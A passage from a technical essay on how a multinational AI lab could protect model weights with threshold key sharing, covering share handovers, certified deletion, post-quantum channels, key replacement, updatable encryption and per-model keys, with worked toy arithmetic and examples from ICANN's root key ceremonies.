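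A joint lab would probably not use any of these schemes directly. They all need a dealer who knows every key, which is what the founders want to avoid, and Barwick and colleagues point out that public announcements alone cannot admit a newcomer who has no private information. The lab can still use the reasoning about when a key must change. A handover can safely keep the old key as long as at least four of the nine states delete their shares. If the lab has no confidence that they will, it needs a new key, as in the situation Blakley and colleagues studied.

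Even then, the new key protects only what the lab encrypts with it. State 9 and five others can still compute the old key and decrypt anything encrypted with it. The 1992 definition does not cover this because it requires secrecy only for the current key.

### The nShield warning

Companies that split administrative keys among their staff have the same problem. Entrust's nShield hardware security modules are protected devices that store and use cryptographic keys. A group of modules shares a master key, and an encrypted archive holds a copy for recovery. The secret that unlocks this archive is split among N smart cards, called the Administrator Card Set (ACS), and any K of them can recover it.

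Entrust's product documentation page *Replace the ACS* explains how to replace the cards when one is lost or damaged. Once enough of the current cards have unlocked the archive, the module creates a new secret, splits it among new cards and makes a new archive protected by it. Entrust recommends erasing the old cards as soon as the new set exists. An attacker with the old set and a copy of the old host data "could still re-create all your keys", and with a current backup could also recover keys created after the replacement.

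The replacement goes further than a handover in that the new cards hold shares of a new secret. It still doesn't lock out the old cards, because the old archive contains the same master key. A lab that replaced its shared key but kept the same file keys for its models would have a similar weakness.

The lab's situation is closely parallel, with the old cards corresponding to the old shares, the old host data to an old copy of the ciphertext, and the keys created later to models trained after a state has left. Entrust describes a risk in its own design and reports no attack, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate such a risk. Its remedy works for a company that can collect the old cards from its employees and erase them, but a joint lab has no comparable power over a former member's key office.

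### Two conditions for safety

Old shares cannot open a given ciphertext if at least one of two conditions holds:

- In every past epoch of the key that locks it, fewer than k shares survive.
- No copy of the ciphertext remains within reach of anyone who could gather k shares from one epoch.

The first condition must hold for every epoch separately. A lab that keeps the same key through twenty annual handovers must close twenty past epochs, which takes at least 80 deletions (own arithmetic), and a single epoch left open is enough to expose the key. But not every member has to be reliable. If four states always delete their old shares, they close every epoch in which all four were among the nine holders, whatever the other five do.

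The second condition is hard to meet for weights stored in several countries. A host state can copy the file before leaving, and changing the shares or keys later does not affect that copy. If six former members have an old model's ciphertext and six shares from the same epoch, the lab has permanently lost control of that model.

The lab can still protect later models by replacing the key, which restarts the count. If it does this after the third departure in the slow series, the three former members will have no share of the new key, and reconstructing that key will take six shares from a single one of its epochs. If three more founders then left with their first-epoch shares of the old key, the six former members could reconstruct it, but it would decrypt only ciphertext from before the replacement (own arithmetic).

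## Deleting old shares and the copies in recorded messages

A 32-byte share is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so an official can copy it onto a slip of paper in a few minutes. If a state later announces that it has deleted its share, its partners cannot check whether such a copy exists. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, by Bartusek and Raizes, starts from the problem that anyone who has held an ordinary share may have stored a copy, and nothing done afterwards can rule that out. One answer is to prevent the state from ever seeing its own share.

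### Hardware that keeps the share inside

A hardware security module can hold a share and compute with it without releasing it. For this to work in a joint lab, the module has to carry out every step that involves the share. It generates its own communication keys, decrypts the numbers that arrive in a handover and adds them up. It also computes the partial results for threshold decryption and picks the random polynomials for the next handover. Only encrypted numbers, commitments and partial results leave the module. When the epoch ends, the module erases the share and signs a statement confirming the erasure.

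Such a statement is stronger evidence than a government's word because it covers the share's whole lifetime. Before sending anything, the other states check the manufacturer's certificate for the module's public key, so they know the numbers are going into a genuine device. Only four of the nine modules have to work as promised, since four deletions are enough to close an epoch.

The weak point is the manufacturer, which could certify a module that secretly exports shares, and the government of the country where it is based might be able to compel it to. A state with a good laboratory might also extract a share from a genuine module it holds. A suspended state can disconnect its module before the erase order arrives. The share then survives, and the module will keep computing with it unless its software first requires a fresh signed confirmation from the other states that the epoch is still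 current.

Hardware of this kind also wears out or goes off the market. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, kept the root key, the signing key that the domain name system's security depends on, in such modules. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), it learned in April 2023 that the manufacturer of its modules was ending production. The modules could not move a key to another vendor's device, so ICANN had to create a new root key on new hardware. A lab could avoid having to create a new key, because a handover can pass the existing key from old modules to new ones without any module releasing its share. However, both types of module would have to run the handover protocol internally, which would probably require custom software.

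The new modules also have a lower level of certification. ICANN says the main difference in physical security is that modules at the highest level detect an attempt to open the case and wipe themselves, even when switched off. This requires constant power from a battery, which ICANN regards as a possible point of failure. ICANN decided it needed no extra safeguards because it would respond to a break-in at its site the same way with either type of module. A joint lab might decide differently, because it has to guard against the government that owns the building.

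### The cards for the root key

ICANN's arrangements for the root key are probably the best-documented example of a key in the custody of people from many organisations. The key is stored in modules at two guarded sites, one on each US coast. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the rulebook of the ICANN unit that operates the key, gives two groups of outsiders a role. Three of the seven "crypto officers" assigned to a site are needed to activate a module there. If the modules are lost, five of seven "recovery key share holders" can rebuild the master key that encrypts the backups.

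According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), each crypto officer's card stays in a safe deposit box inside a safe at the site. The officer has only a metal key to the box, and opening it also takes a second key, which an IANA administrator holds. The recovery holders take their shares away on smart cards in sealed tamper-evident bags and keep them in a bank box or somewhere similar. Once a year they have to prove that they still have them. A joint lab would need a former member to prove that it no longer has its share, which is much harder.

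IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it in the policy, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the witnesses.

When a crypto officer resigns, the outgoing and incoming officers open the box together and check its contents. IANA then changes the lock, or assigns a different box, and gives the new officer two metal keys. The 2022 procedure does not create a new card. When a recovery holder resigns, the successor receives the same share. An administrator and a witness check the serial number on the sealed bag and pass the bag to the successor, who inspects it for tampering.

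IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists nine replacements of crypto officers between November 2022 and November 2025 but only one reissue of the officers' cards, in February 2023 (own count). The new modules introduced in 2024 were also to come with new cards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) records a more thorough change that April, when IANA replaced two recovery holders and reissued the recovery credentials on the same day. Under the 2022 procedure, issuing new recovery shares requires all seven holders to attend, and IANA has to load the new master key into every module.

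ICANN can pass old shares on to new holders because it keeps the encrypted backups in safes at its own sites. Five former holders who had copied their shares would still have to break into one of those safes to get a backup. A lab that stores its encrypted weights in several countries cannot rely on keeping the ciphertext out of reach.

A signing key is also easier to retire than a decryption key, because a stolen copy is of little use once software stops accepting the key. An old decryption key still opens every ciphertext made for it. ICANN, for example, switched to the new root signing key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS.

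The joint lab could still borrow some of ICANN's rules. If IANA loses track of a backup card or module in transit, it must treat the key stored there as compromised and may not use it. The lab could likewise assume that an old share survives if its custody record has a gap. When IANA destroys an expired key, staff delete it from each module, check that it is gone, and destroy the backups that contain it. IANA also broadcasts the ceremonies live and publishes the scripts, logs and audit footage, so people outside the room can act as witnesses too.

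### Keeping the shares at a common site

If all nine states kept their share cards or modules in one vault, their representatives could watch each one being destroyed, but whoever controls the building would also control all nine shares. Under the IANA procedure, staff can force open the box of an officer whose key is missing. This is sensible protection against lost keys, but it shows that the officers' control depends on the site operator following the rules, and a host government could open six boxes by force.

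Witnesses also need to know that a card has no duplicate. ICANN's plan for its new modules is inconsistent about when operators can copy a set of credentials. According to one passage they can do so at any time, and according to another only when they first create the set. A lab would have to settle this question before it treated destroying a card as deleting its share.

The states could reduce their dependence on the host by dividing each share between a module at home and a module at the common site. In the earlier small example, a share of 6 modulo 31 could be 20 at home plus 17 at the site. During a handover, each sender would split its number for a state in the same way and send the two parts separately, so that the state never saw its whole share. Threshold decryption would still work, since multiplying A²⁰ by A¹⁷ gives the same result as A⁶. At the end of the epoch, witnesses would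 watch the destruction of the nine site parts, and any copies of the home parts would become useless. The host would hold nine site parts, which reveal nothing by themselves. (This combination is our own suggestion and not a published protocol.)

The division would not help if a state colluded with the site's staff to copy its site part before the ceremony. It would also give the host a veto, because nobody could open the weights without the site modules. If two sites in different countries each held the parts for some of the states, no single host could seize or block all the site parts.

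### Proofs of secure erasure

Another approach is to test the device. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik described how a small device can prove to a verifier that it has overwritten its memory. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory, followed by a secret value. The device uses the secret value to compute a checksum of the data, which it returns. Because the secret value arrives last, the device cannot compute the checksum as the data come in and discard them along the way. A device that had kept a 32-byte share would have no room for 32 bytes of the data and would have to guess them to produce the right checksum, with a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing correctly (own arithmetic).

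The verifier must send more data to a device with more memory. Filling a one-terabyte disk over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about two and a quarter hours (own arithmetic), which a key office could tolerate. Later designs reduce the traffic. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) has the verifier send much less data, which the device feeds into a computation it can finish only by using its memory.

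These proofs assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. A hidden chip could hold the share while the device overwrites everything else. Most designs also assume that the device has no outside help, because a second computer could store the random data and compute the answer. Bursuc and colleagues showed in 2024 that a proof can still work when the device has a helper, provided that communication between them is slow enough for the verifier to detect the help from late answers.

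Even a perfect erasure proof shows only that one device no longer held the share when it was tested. If an official copied the share last year, the device still passes the test and the copy still exists. An erasure proof is therefore useful only with other evidence that the share never left the device. Non-exporting hardware provides such evidence, but outsiders generally cannot access its internal memory to fill it with random data. The states could use an erasure proof at the end of an epoch on simpler devices that had been under joint guard since the handover.

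### Certified deletion with quantum shares

Quantum states can get around the copying problem, because reading certain information from one destroys other information in it. In 2020, Broadbent and Islam proposed using this for encryption. In the basic method, a dealer prepares a string of particles, such as photons, each carrying a random bit in one of two incompatible forms. Reading a particle in the wrong form gives a random answer and erases the original bit. Bits in the first form hide the secret, and bits in the second form are traps. The holder does not know which form each particle's bit is in.

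To delete the secret, the holder reads every particle in the second form and reports the results. This erases the bits that hid the secret, and the dealer checks the results that belong to the traps. A holder that had read everything in the first form would have to guess those results. With 100 traps, its chance of guessing them all is one in 2¹⁰⁰ (own arithmetic).

*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) uses this idea to split a secret into a quantum share and an ordinary share, both needed to read it. After the holder of the quantum share deletes it and the dealer accepts the certificate, even someone with the ordinary share and unlimited computing power cannot recover the secret.

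Bartusek and Raizes extend this to larger groups in two ways. Their first construction would work as follows for the nine states:

1. The dealer splits the key into nine ordinary shares with a threshold of six.
2. It splits each of these shares into a quantum part and an ordinary part, with the two-share scheme.
3. It splits each ordinary part among all nine states, again with a threshold of six.
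4. Each state receives the quantum part of its own share and one piece of each of the nine ordinary parts.

Six states together can rebuild the ordinary parts, combine them with their own quantum parts and recover six shares of the key. A single state cannot read its own share, so it cannot write it down. Once four states have certifiably deleted their quantum parts, at most five shares can ever become readable, even if somebody later collects everything that remains (own arithmetic).

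The theorem for this construction covers any rule about which groups may recover the key. It requires that the groups holding shares do not communicate with one another until they have deleted their shares, although they may hold quantum particles entangled in advance. Without that condition, six states could read the key and then delete their shares. Governments talk to one another constantly, so the condition is a poor fit for a joint lab.

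The second construction suits the lab better. It works only for thresholds, but it meets the earlier definition, which counts only the shares that an attacker has not deleted. It therefore accounts for a single attacker who takes over holders one after another and deletes some shares to avoid suspicion. Bartusek and Raizes also show that the dealer can make these shares from unentangled quantum bits.

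Equipment for sending encryption keys by photon already prepares and measures quantum bits of this kind. Storage is the difficulty, because each state would have to keep its quantum share intact for an epoch, perhaps a year. The dealer would also need a way to deliver the share, such as a quantum link or a portable quantum memory. The construction relies on a dealer who knows the key and checks the deletions, and the theorems do not cover a refresh or handover without such a dealer.

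No laboratory appears to have demonstrated the threshold scheme, and recent work on certified deletion is still largely theoretical. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) reduces the quantum data needed per bit of the message. It also describes certificates that anyone can check with a public key, which would let all nine states verify a deletion without relying on the dealer. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets a sender without quantum equipment upload an encrypted message by exchanging ordinary messages with a quantum server. But nobody can certify the deletion of ordinary messages, and a recording of the exchange determines the quantum state, so the method probably can't guarantee secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

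### What a recorded handover contains

Ordinary handovers have the same weakness. The old states send the new ones encrypted numbers, and anyone on the network can store them. If the lab posts these messages on a shared record so that absent states can catch up, every member has a complete set of them.

In the handover from nine states to ten with a threshold of seven, if state 10 deletes its share but keeps the private key that decrypts its messages, it can look up its six numbers on the record and add them up again to rebuild the share. A state deleting its share therefore also has to delete everything that could rebuild it, including this key.

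An attacker who records one full handover and can break its encryption can recover the key without any state's cooperation, even if all the states have deleted every share they ever held. Each of the six sending states sends out nine points on its polynomial. Any seven of them reveal that state's weighted share, and the six weighted shares add up to the key (own arithmetic).

Later improvements in encryption do not protect messages that somebody has already stored. Geihs and Buchmann (2018), in *ELSA*, contrast this with signatures, whose validity a group can extend by adding new timestamps before the old method becomes weak. Secrecy cannot be extended this way, so the encryption of the lab's first handover has to be strong enough from the start to last as long as the key is worth stealing.

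### Forward-secure encryption and Groth's protocol

The simplest precaution is for each new state to create a pair of communication keys for one handover and delete the private key afterwards. An intruder who breaks in later will then find nothing that can decrypt the recorded messages. The 1995 refresh protocol already replaces communication keys at every update. The drawback is that every state has to publish a new public key before each handover.

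Forward-secure encryption does the same while keeping a single public key. The private key changes every epoch, and each version can be used to compute the next one but not the previous one. Canetti, Halevi and Katz showed in 2003 how to do this efficiently with a binary tree whose leaves stand for epochs. Each key in the tree can generate the keys on the branches below it, but none above or beside it.

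With eight epochs, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, a state begins with keys for 000, 001, the branch 01 and the branch 1. After the first epoch it deletes the key for 000. After the second it deletes the key for 001, uses the branch 01 key to create the keys for 010 and 011, and then deletes the branch 01 key. It never holds more than four keys, and with about a million epochs it would hold at most 21 (own arithmetic). A sender encrypts with the fixed public key and the epoch number.

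Groth's *Non-interactive distributed key generation and key resharing* (2021) builds a handover on encryption of this type. The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, uses this handover when the list of machines that hold a shared signing key changes. As in the protocol of Yurek and colleagues, each old holder publishes its encrypted numbers with a proof that anyone can check, so the handover has no accusation stage.

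The encryption hides each number in an exponent, which makes the proofs practical, but the receiver must then search for the exponent. Groth therefore divides the numbers into small chunks. If each chunk has 16 bits, a 256-bit number takes 16 chunks with 65,536 possible values each (own arithmetic), which a computer can search quickly.

If a state follows the rules, forward secrecy protects its earlier messages from an intruder who breaks in later. But a government could keep its first private key, derive all the later ones from it, and decrypt every handover message it has ever received. To prevent this, the key would have to be kept in the same non-exporting hardware as the share. Groth's scheme also relies on elliptic curves, so an attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate the private keys from the public ones.

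The lab would gain less from the fixed public key than a blockchain does. Its membership would change only every few years, and nine governments can easily exchange new keys each time, so they can choose a type of encryption that quantum computers are not expected to break.

### Protection against quantum computers

NIST, the American standards agency, published such a method, called ML-KEM, in August 2024. The receiver publishes a public key, which the sender uses to create a random secret and a ciphertext that only the receiver can turn back into that secret. The sender then encrypts the handover number with an ordinary cipher, using the secret as the key, and the receiver decrypts it with the same secret. At the highest security level, the public key and the ciphertext are 1,568 bytes each. The ciphertexts for the 54 messages of the handover to ten states would total about 85 kilobytes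 (own arithmetic).

ML-KEM depends on a mathematical problem that researchers have studied for less time than the problems behind older methods, so a state may worry that someone will solve it in the coming decades. The usual precaution is to combine ML-KEM with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. The message signatures are less urgent because they only have to resist forgery until the handover is over and its record is secure.

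Protecting the messages is not enough if the lab uses ElGamal, because a quantum computer could get the shared key from gˢ without any recorded messages. Feldman's commitments have the same weakness. A lab that wants its handovers to withstand quantum computers must also change its shared key and its commitments. Pedersen's commitments would keep the coefficients hidden even from a quantum computer, but a member with a quantum computer could pass off false numbers as correct during a handover.

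### Channels that do not depend on computing limits

A one-time pad keeps a message secret without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve. Two states share a random number, the pad, in advance and use it only once. To send 13 modulo 31 with a pad of 25, the sender adds the two to get 38 and transmits the remainder, 7. The receiver subtracts 25 to get −18, which equals 13 modulo 31. An eavesdropper who sees the 7 can't work out the message, even with a future computer, because every number from 0 to 30 is still equally likely (own arithmetic).

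Handover messages are short enough to encrypt with pads, which are usually impractical because they must be as long as the messages. The 54 numbers take up 1,728 bytes, and a one-megabyte pad would cover more than 31,000 numbers between two states (own arithmetic). Diplomatic couriers could deliver enough pad material for the lab's lifetime in a single trip, or carry the handover numbers themselves. Under IANA's rules, couriers with key material should not travel together, and on arrival they all check that the bags are still sealed.

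Geihs and Buchmann suggest producing the pads by quantum key distribution, as does *PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2017). In this method, two parties exchange photons and can detect an eavesdropper from the disturbance that eavesdropping causes. The recipient measures the photons on arrival, so the method needs no long-term quantum storage, unlike certified deletion. It does need special links and a reliable way for the parties to authenticate each other. Since the parties need only a few kilobytes of pad every few years, using a courier seems simpler.

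A state also has to delete its pads, because if it keeps them it can decrypt its old handover messages from the record, just as it could with an old private key. A perfectly secret channel keeps outsiders from learning the shares but doesn't control what the recipient does with them.

The weights are still encrypted with an ordinary cipher, whose security depends on limits to an attacker's computing power. Geihs and Buchmann avoid this in ELSA by dividing the data itself among the holders and refreshing those shares. In their simulation of a century of storage for 12,000 files of 10 kilobytes each, each holder ended up needing 748 megabytes. A trillion-weight model would have 2-terabyte shares, so a single refresh among nine states would move 144 terabytes (own arithmetic). Making the channels equally strong would require pads of the same length. There would then be no ciphertext for an old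 key to open, but six old shares from the same epoch would still reveal the weights. Each share would have to be stored on a disk rather than a slip of paper, but any government could afford one.

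## Replacing the key and re-encrypting the weights

If the members doubt that four states have deleted their old shares, they have to assume that somebody may one day recover the old key. They can make a new, unrelated key, re-encrypt the weights under it and destroy every copy of the old ciphertext. If all three steps succeed, the old key has nothing left to decrypt, so it no longer matters whether the departed state deleted its share. The members could make the new key and re-encrypt the weights in an afternoon, but they may never be sure that they have destroyed every copy of the old ciphertext.

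### Generating the new key together

A dealer who made the new key would know it, so the states have to generate it jointly. In distributed key generation, every state acts as the dealer for one part of the key. Pedersen published the first protocol for this in 1991. Suppose state 9 has left and the other eight keep a threshold of six. They exchange and check numbers as in a refresh, but each state's polynomial now has a random constant term, which is the state's contribution to the key. Each state also publishes a commitment to that term. It then adds up the new numbers, leaving out its old share, and the sum is its share of the new key. The eight contributions add up to the new key, which no state ever sees, and the product of the commitments to them is the new public key.

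In the small example, states 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 might pick the constant terms 4, 19, 8, 22 and 5. These add up to 58, so the new key is 27 modulo 31. With g = 13, the states publish the commitments 260, 49, 113, 47 and 270. Their product is 250 modulo 311, which matches 13²⁷ (own arithmetic).

Two hostile states can bias the choice of key, which should be random. Suppose states 5 and 6 wait until all the commitments are public. They can then work out that the public key will be 250 with state 6's contribution and 47 without it (own arithmetic). If they prefer 47, state 5 accuses state 6, state 6 fails to answer, and the others drop its contribution. The pair still don't know the private key. A longer protocol prevents the bias by hiding the contributions until the states have settled whose will count.

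*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) compares the two protocols and shows that Pedersen's is good enough for certain systems whose security reduces to the discrete logarithm problem (finding the exponent s from g and gˢ). These include a threshold version of Schnorr signatures. ElGamal encryption needs a stronger assumption, so a joint lab should probably use the longer protocol.

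A failed key generation does much less damage than a failed handover, because no ciphertext depends on the new key yet. The states can exclude the culprit and start again. A suspended state also can't block key generation by withholding its old share, because making a new key doesn't require the old shares.

Re-encrypting an existing model, however, takes six old shares, because the lab must first decrypt the old ciphertext. If four states leave, the other five can protect future models with a new key but cannot re-encrypt the old ones. They can still re-encrypt a model that is running in a data centre they control, because the data centre already holds its weights in readable form.

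### Who sees the weights

*Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) describes two ordinary ways for a company to change the key to encrypted files it keeps with a cloud provider. The company can download the files, re-encrypt them on its own machines and upload them again, or it can send both keys to the provider, which can then read all the files. Either way, the company has to trust the provider to discard the old ciphertext.

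To re-encrypt the weights, a machine must first decrypt them, and whoever controls that machine can copy them. The machine can process the file in small pieces so that it never holds the whole model at once, but a dishonest operator could save each piece. The best place to do this is probably a data centre that already runs the model, because its host government has already had the opportunity to copy the weights. Sending the file to a new site would give another government that opportunity.

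### Changing only the outer layer

The lab could avoid decrypting the weights by changing the key that protects the file key. In the ElGamal arrangement described earlier, a file key K encrypts the weights, and the pair A = gʳ and B = K · hʳ encrypts K under the shared key. Cryptographers call K a data key and the pair a wrapped key. To move a model to a new shared key with public value h′, the lab needs to replace only the pair, which is less than 100 bytes on a modern elliptic curve.

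Six states can even do this without anyone seeing K. Each of them computes its part of hʳ, as in threshold decryption, but doesn't send it openly. Instead it picks a random number rᵢ, divides h′ to the power rᵢ by its part of hʳ, and publishes the result together with g to the power rᵢ. Multiplying B by the six results cancels hʳ and leaves K locked under h′. The product of the six powers of g is the new A. (This is our own construction from the ElGamal formulas and comes without a security proof.)

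Commercial services work in much the same way. *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, 2017) examined the two-layer method that Amazon and Google used for stored data. Changing the outer key takes the same short time whatever the file's size, and appears to satisfy the regulations that require companies to change keys. But K stays the same. A main reason for changing keys is to limit the damage when they are stolen, yet Everspaugh and colleagues could prove the method secure only against an attacker who has none of the owner's keys.

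For the lab, the unchanged file key causes trouble in two ways:

- **State 9 kept the old pair.** If it later gathers five more old shares from the same epoch, it can compute K. It can then open the current ciphertext as well as any old copy, because the lab never changed the encryption of the weights themselves.
- **State 9 once saw K.** When six states agree to open a model, the machine that combines their answers obtains K. If that machine stood in state 9's data centre, the state may have written K down, and it can open the re-wrapped model without a single share.

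Entrust's warning about old nShield cards concerns a similar weakness. Everspaugh and colleagues call the second case an exfiltration attack. They admit that one can argue it is unimportant, since an attacker who had both the key and the ciphertext could have read the data at the time, but they reply that the attacker needs to smuggle out much less. A file key is 32 bytes long, while a large model is about 2 terabytes, more than 60 billion times as large (own arithmetic). Security staff who watch a data centre's outgoing traffic might well notice the model leaving, but they have little chance of noticing the key.

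An improvement by Everspaugh and colleagues, which needs little computation, splits the file key into two halves. One half goes inside the wrapped key and the other is stored next to the ciphertext, and both change with every new outer key. For example, a file key of 22 modulo 31 could be 9 plus 13 before the change and 14 plus 8 after it. An old half of 9 and a new half of 8 give 17, which doesn't decrypt the file (own arithmetic). This stops a leaver who kept only the old wrapped half, but not one who kept both old halves or K itself. To stop those leavers, the lab has to change the file key too and re-encrypt the entire file.

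### Updatable encryption

*Key Homomorphic PRFs and Their Applications* (Boneh, Lewi and colleagues, 2013) proposed updatable encryption, which lets a storage provider re-encrypt a file without being able to read it. The method was meant for a company that stores data in the cloud and wants to lock out employees who leave.

The owner encrypts each block of the file by adding a random-looking number F(k, j), which depends on the key k and the block's position j. The function F satisfies F(k, j) + F(k′, j) = F(k + k′, j). To change the key from k to k′, the owner sends the provider a short update token, k′ − k. The provider adds F(k′ − k, j) to every block, which leaves the blocks encrypted under k′.

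A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 31 and a function that multiplies the key by 4, which would be insecure in practice. With an old key of 5, a block with the value 12 is encrypted as 12 + 20 = 32, which is 1 modulo 31. To change the key to 9, the owner sends the provider the difference between the keys, 9 − 5 = 4, as a token. The provider multiplies the token by 4, adds the result to the encrypted block and stores 1 + 16 = 17, without ever seeing the 12. Anyone with the new key can recover the block by computing 17 − 36 = −19, which is 12 modulo 31 (own arithmetic throughout).

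If state 9 copied the file before the change, however, its copy still contains the 1, and the old key still gives 1 − 20 = −19, or 12. The token changes only the files somebody applies it to. In this simple version, anyone with the old key and the token can also add 5 and 4 to get the new key. According to the 2013 paper, former employees therefore lose access only if the provider deletes the old tokens and the old versions of the ciphertext.

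Everspaugh and colleagues later found an error in the 2013 security proof. They found no attack, but they gave reasons to doubt that the proof can be repaired. Their own scheme, ReCrypt, meets a stricter definition of security. The attacker submits two ciphertexts of equal length and may know the keys to both. The system re-encrypts one of them under a key the attacker does not have, and the attacker must have almost no better than an even chance of telling which one it was. An attacker with a saved file key that still worked could decrypt the result and identify it, so ReCrypt makes saved file keys useless against the new ciphertext. The definition does not cover the secrecy of the two old ciphertexts, which the attacker already had.

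### What re-encryption costs

A model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per weight. At an assumed 5 gigabytes a second, a machine can decrypt and re-encrypt it in 420 seconds, or seven minutes (own arithmetic). That speed is reasonable for a well-equipped server, because Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues give a peak of 4.45 gigabytes a second for AES, the most common cipher, on a single processor core. A server can decrypt on some cores and encrypt on others if its disks keep up.

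Updatable encryption is slower than ordinary re-encryption, by an amount that depends on the scheme. We extrapolated the table's figures for 2.1 terabytes from published single-core speeds, except for ordinary re-encryption, where we used the assumed 5 gigabytes a second.

| Method | Time for 2.1 terabytes | Does the process decrypt the weights? | Does a saved file key open the new ciphertext? |
|---|---|---|---|
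| New outer key only | Seconds at most | No | Yes |
| Ordinary re-encryption with a new file key | 7 minutes | Yes | No |
| ReCrypt | 210 days | No | No |
| Lattice-based scheme (2020) | 7 hours | No | No |
| Nested scheme (2020) | 9 minutes | No | No |

ReCrypt is slow because it does a public-key calculation for every 31 bytes. A thousand cores would bring the time down to about five hours (own arithmetic), which a lab with its own data centres could manage. The two schemes from 2020 are faster but have drawbacks. The lattice-based one, whose security depends on the same family of mathematical problems as ML-KEM, makes the ciphertext 36% larger in its fastest setting. The nested one wraps the data in another layer of encryption at every key change. The owner must decide at the start how many changes to allow, and each change makes decryption slower. Boneh and colleagues recommend it for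 data that will be re-encrypted ten or twenty times. That many re-encryptions would last a joint lab for decades if its membership changed every few years.

In all three updatable schemes, the machine that makes the token still handles the old and new keys. It needs only a short header from the file, not the weights themselves, but anyone who controlled the machine and got hold of the ciphertext could decrypt the weights. The lab would therefore have to guard it as carefully as a machine that re-encrypts in the ordinary way, even if it could put the machine in a country that stores no weights. Given the seven-minute alternative, updatable encryption is mainly attractive because it lets a distant site re-encrypt its own copy without reading it or receiving a new one. But sending a new copy takes only 28 minutes per site at 10 gigabits a second (own arithmetic).

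### Finding the old copies

The old ciphertext is in the lab's main store, in duplicates at other sites and in backups. It may also be on disks that technicians have replaced but not yet destroyed. A state with access to any of these could have made another copy, since 2.1 terabytes fits on one ordinary hard disk. The re-encryption procedure does not reveal how many copies exist.

Destroying ciphertext is in one respect harder than deleting shares. Four deletions are enough to close an epoch, but every copy of the ciphertext must be destroyed, because anyone with the old key can decrypt the weights from a single surviving copy. Key replacement therefore protects old models much less than new ones.

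Copies in the departing state's own territory are the hardest to reach. Under Forethought's plan, half the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in one or more of the other founding countries. If the eight others shared their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total (own arithmetic). A data centre needs a copy of every model it runs, so any host that leaves probably already has the ciphertext of the current models. If the United States left, it would control half the lab's computing power as well as those encrypted copies.

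Forethought would also equip the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members can use. A kill switch can stop a data centre from running a model, but it can't erase a disk that the host has removed from the building. The draft treaty doesn't require a departing member to destroy its copies of the weights or let inspectors look for them.

The lab can make the old ciphertext less useful in advance by storing each wrapped key away from its file. A host with the file and six old shares still couldn't open the model without the right pair A and B. The pair is small enough for the lab to keep only at sites in other countries and to destroy there when the model moves to a new file key. This is our own suggestion, and it doesn't help if the host has already extracted K from a machine in its data centre. Any machine there must receive K to run the model.

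The lab should also test the new ciphertext before it destroys the old one. If the new file is damaged, or if too few states have working shares of the new key, the lab would lose the model when it destroyed the old copies. To test the file, six states could decrypt it once and check the weights against a fingerprint the lab recorded earlier.

### Separate keys for each model

So far, one shared key has locked the file keys of all the models. If the lab generates a separate shared key for each model instead, somebody who recovers one of them can unlock only that model's file keys. This adds little messaging or storage. Generating each key takes as many private messages as a refresh, and a state's shares in a hundred keys take up 3.2 kilobytes (own arithmetic).

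If each model has its own key, the members can decide which models a new state can help decrypt. A tenth state might receive shares only for models the lab trains after it joins, while the original nine keep control of the earlier ones. If the tenth state leaves after two years, it keeps shares only for the models trained in those two years.

They also slow down the gradual leak described earlier, in which one founder leaves each year and every state keeps all its old shares. If one key encrypts all the models, the former members can open even the newest one after the sixth departure. Suppose the lab instead generates a new key at the start of each year for that year's models. After the sixth departure, the former members have six shares of the first year's key but only five of the second year's, because the first founder left before the lab made it. The seventh departure exposes the second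 year's models, and each later departure exposes one more year's. The former members can then only open models that are at least five years old (own arithmetic).

The drawback is that an old model loses key holders as states leave. After three of the nine have gone, all six remaining holders must agree to open it. After a fourth departure, the remaining five cannot open it unless the lab has already given that key to new members or re-encrypted the model. A lab might accept losing access to some old models, but it would have to track which ones it still needs.

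### How fast old weights lose value

The protection a five-year delay offers depends on how valuable old weights still are. One way to estimate this is by how soon the public can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

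The lag varies considerably around the average. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly above the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, a closed model released eight months earlier, although the margins of error overlap. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

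The four-month lag was measured in a market where many companies compete, and Forethought's lab is meant to end that competition. Its members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, and countries that wanted to stay in good standing would need permission to train models above a certain size. If this worked, open models would fall further behind and the lab's old weights would stay valuable for longer. Four months is therefore closer to a lower limit for such a lab than to a forecast. If the lag did stay that short, weights from five years ago would have almost no commercial value, and a state that left and decrypted last year's model would gain little that it could not download.

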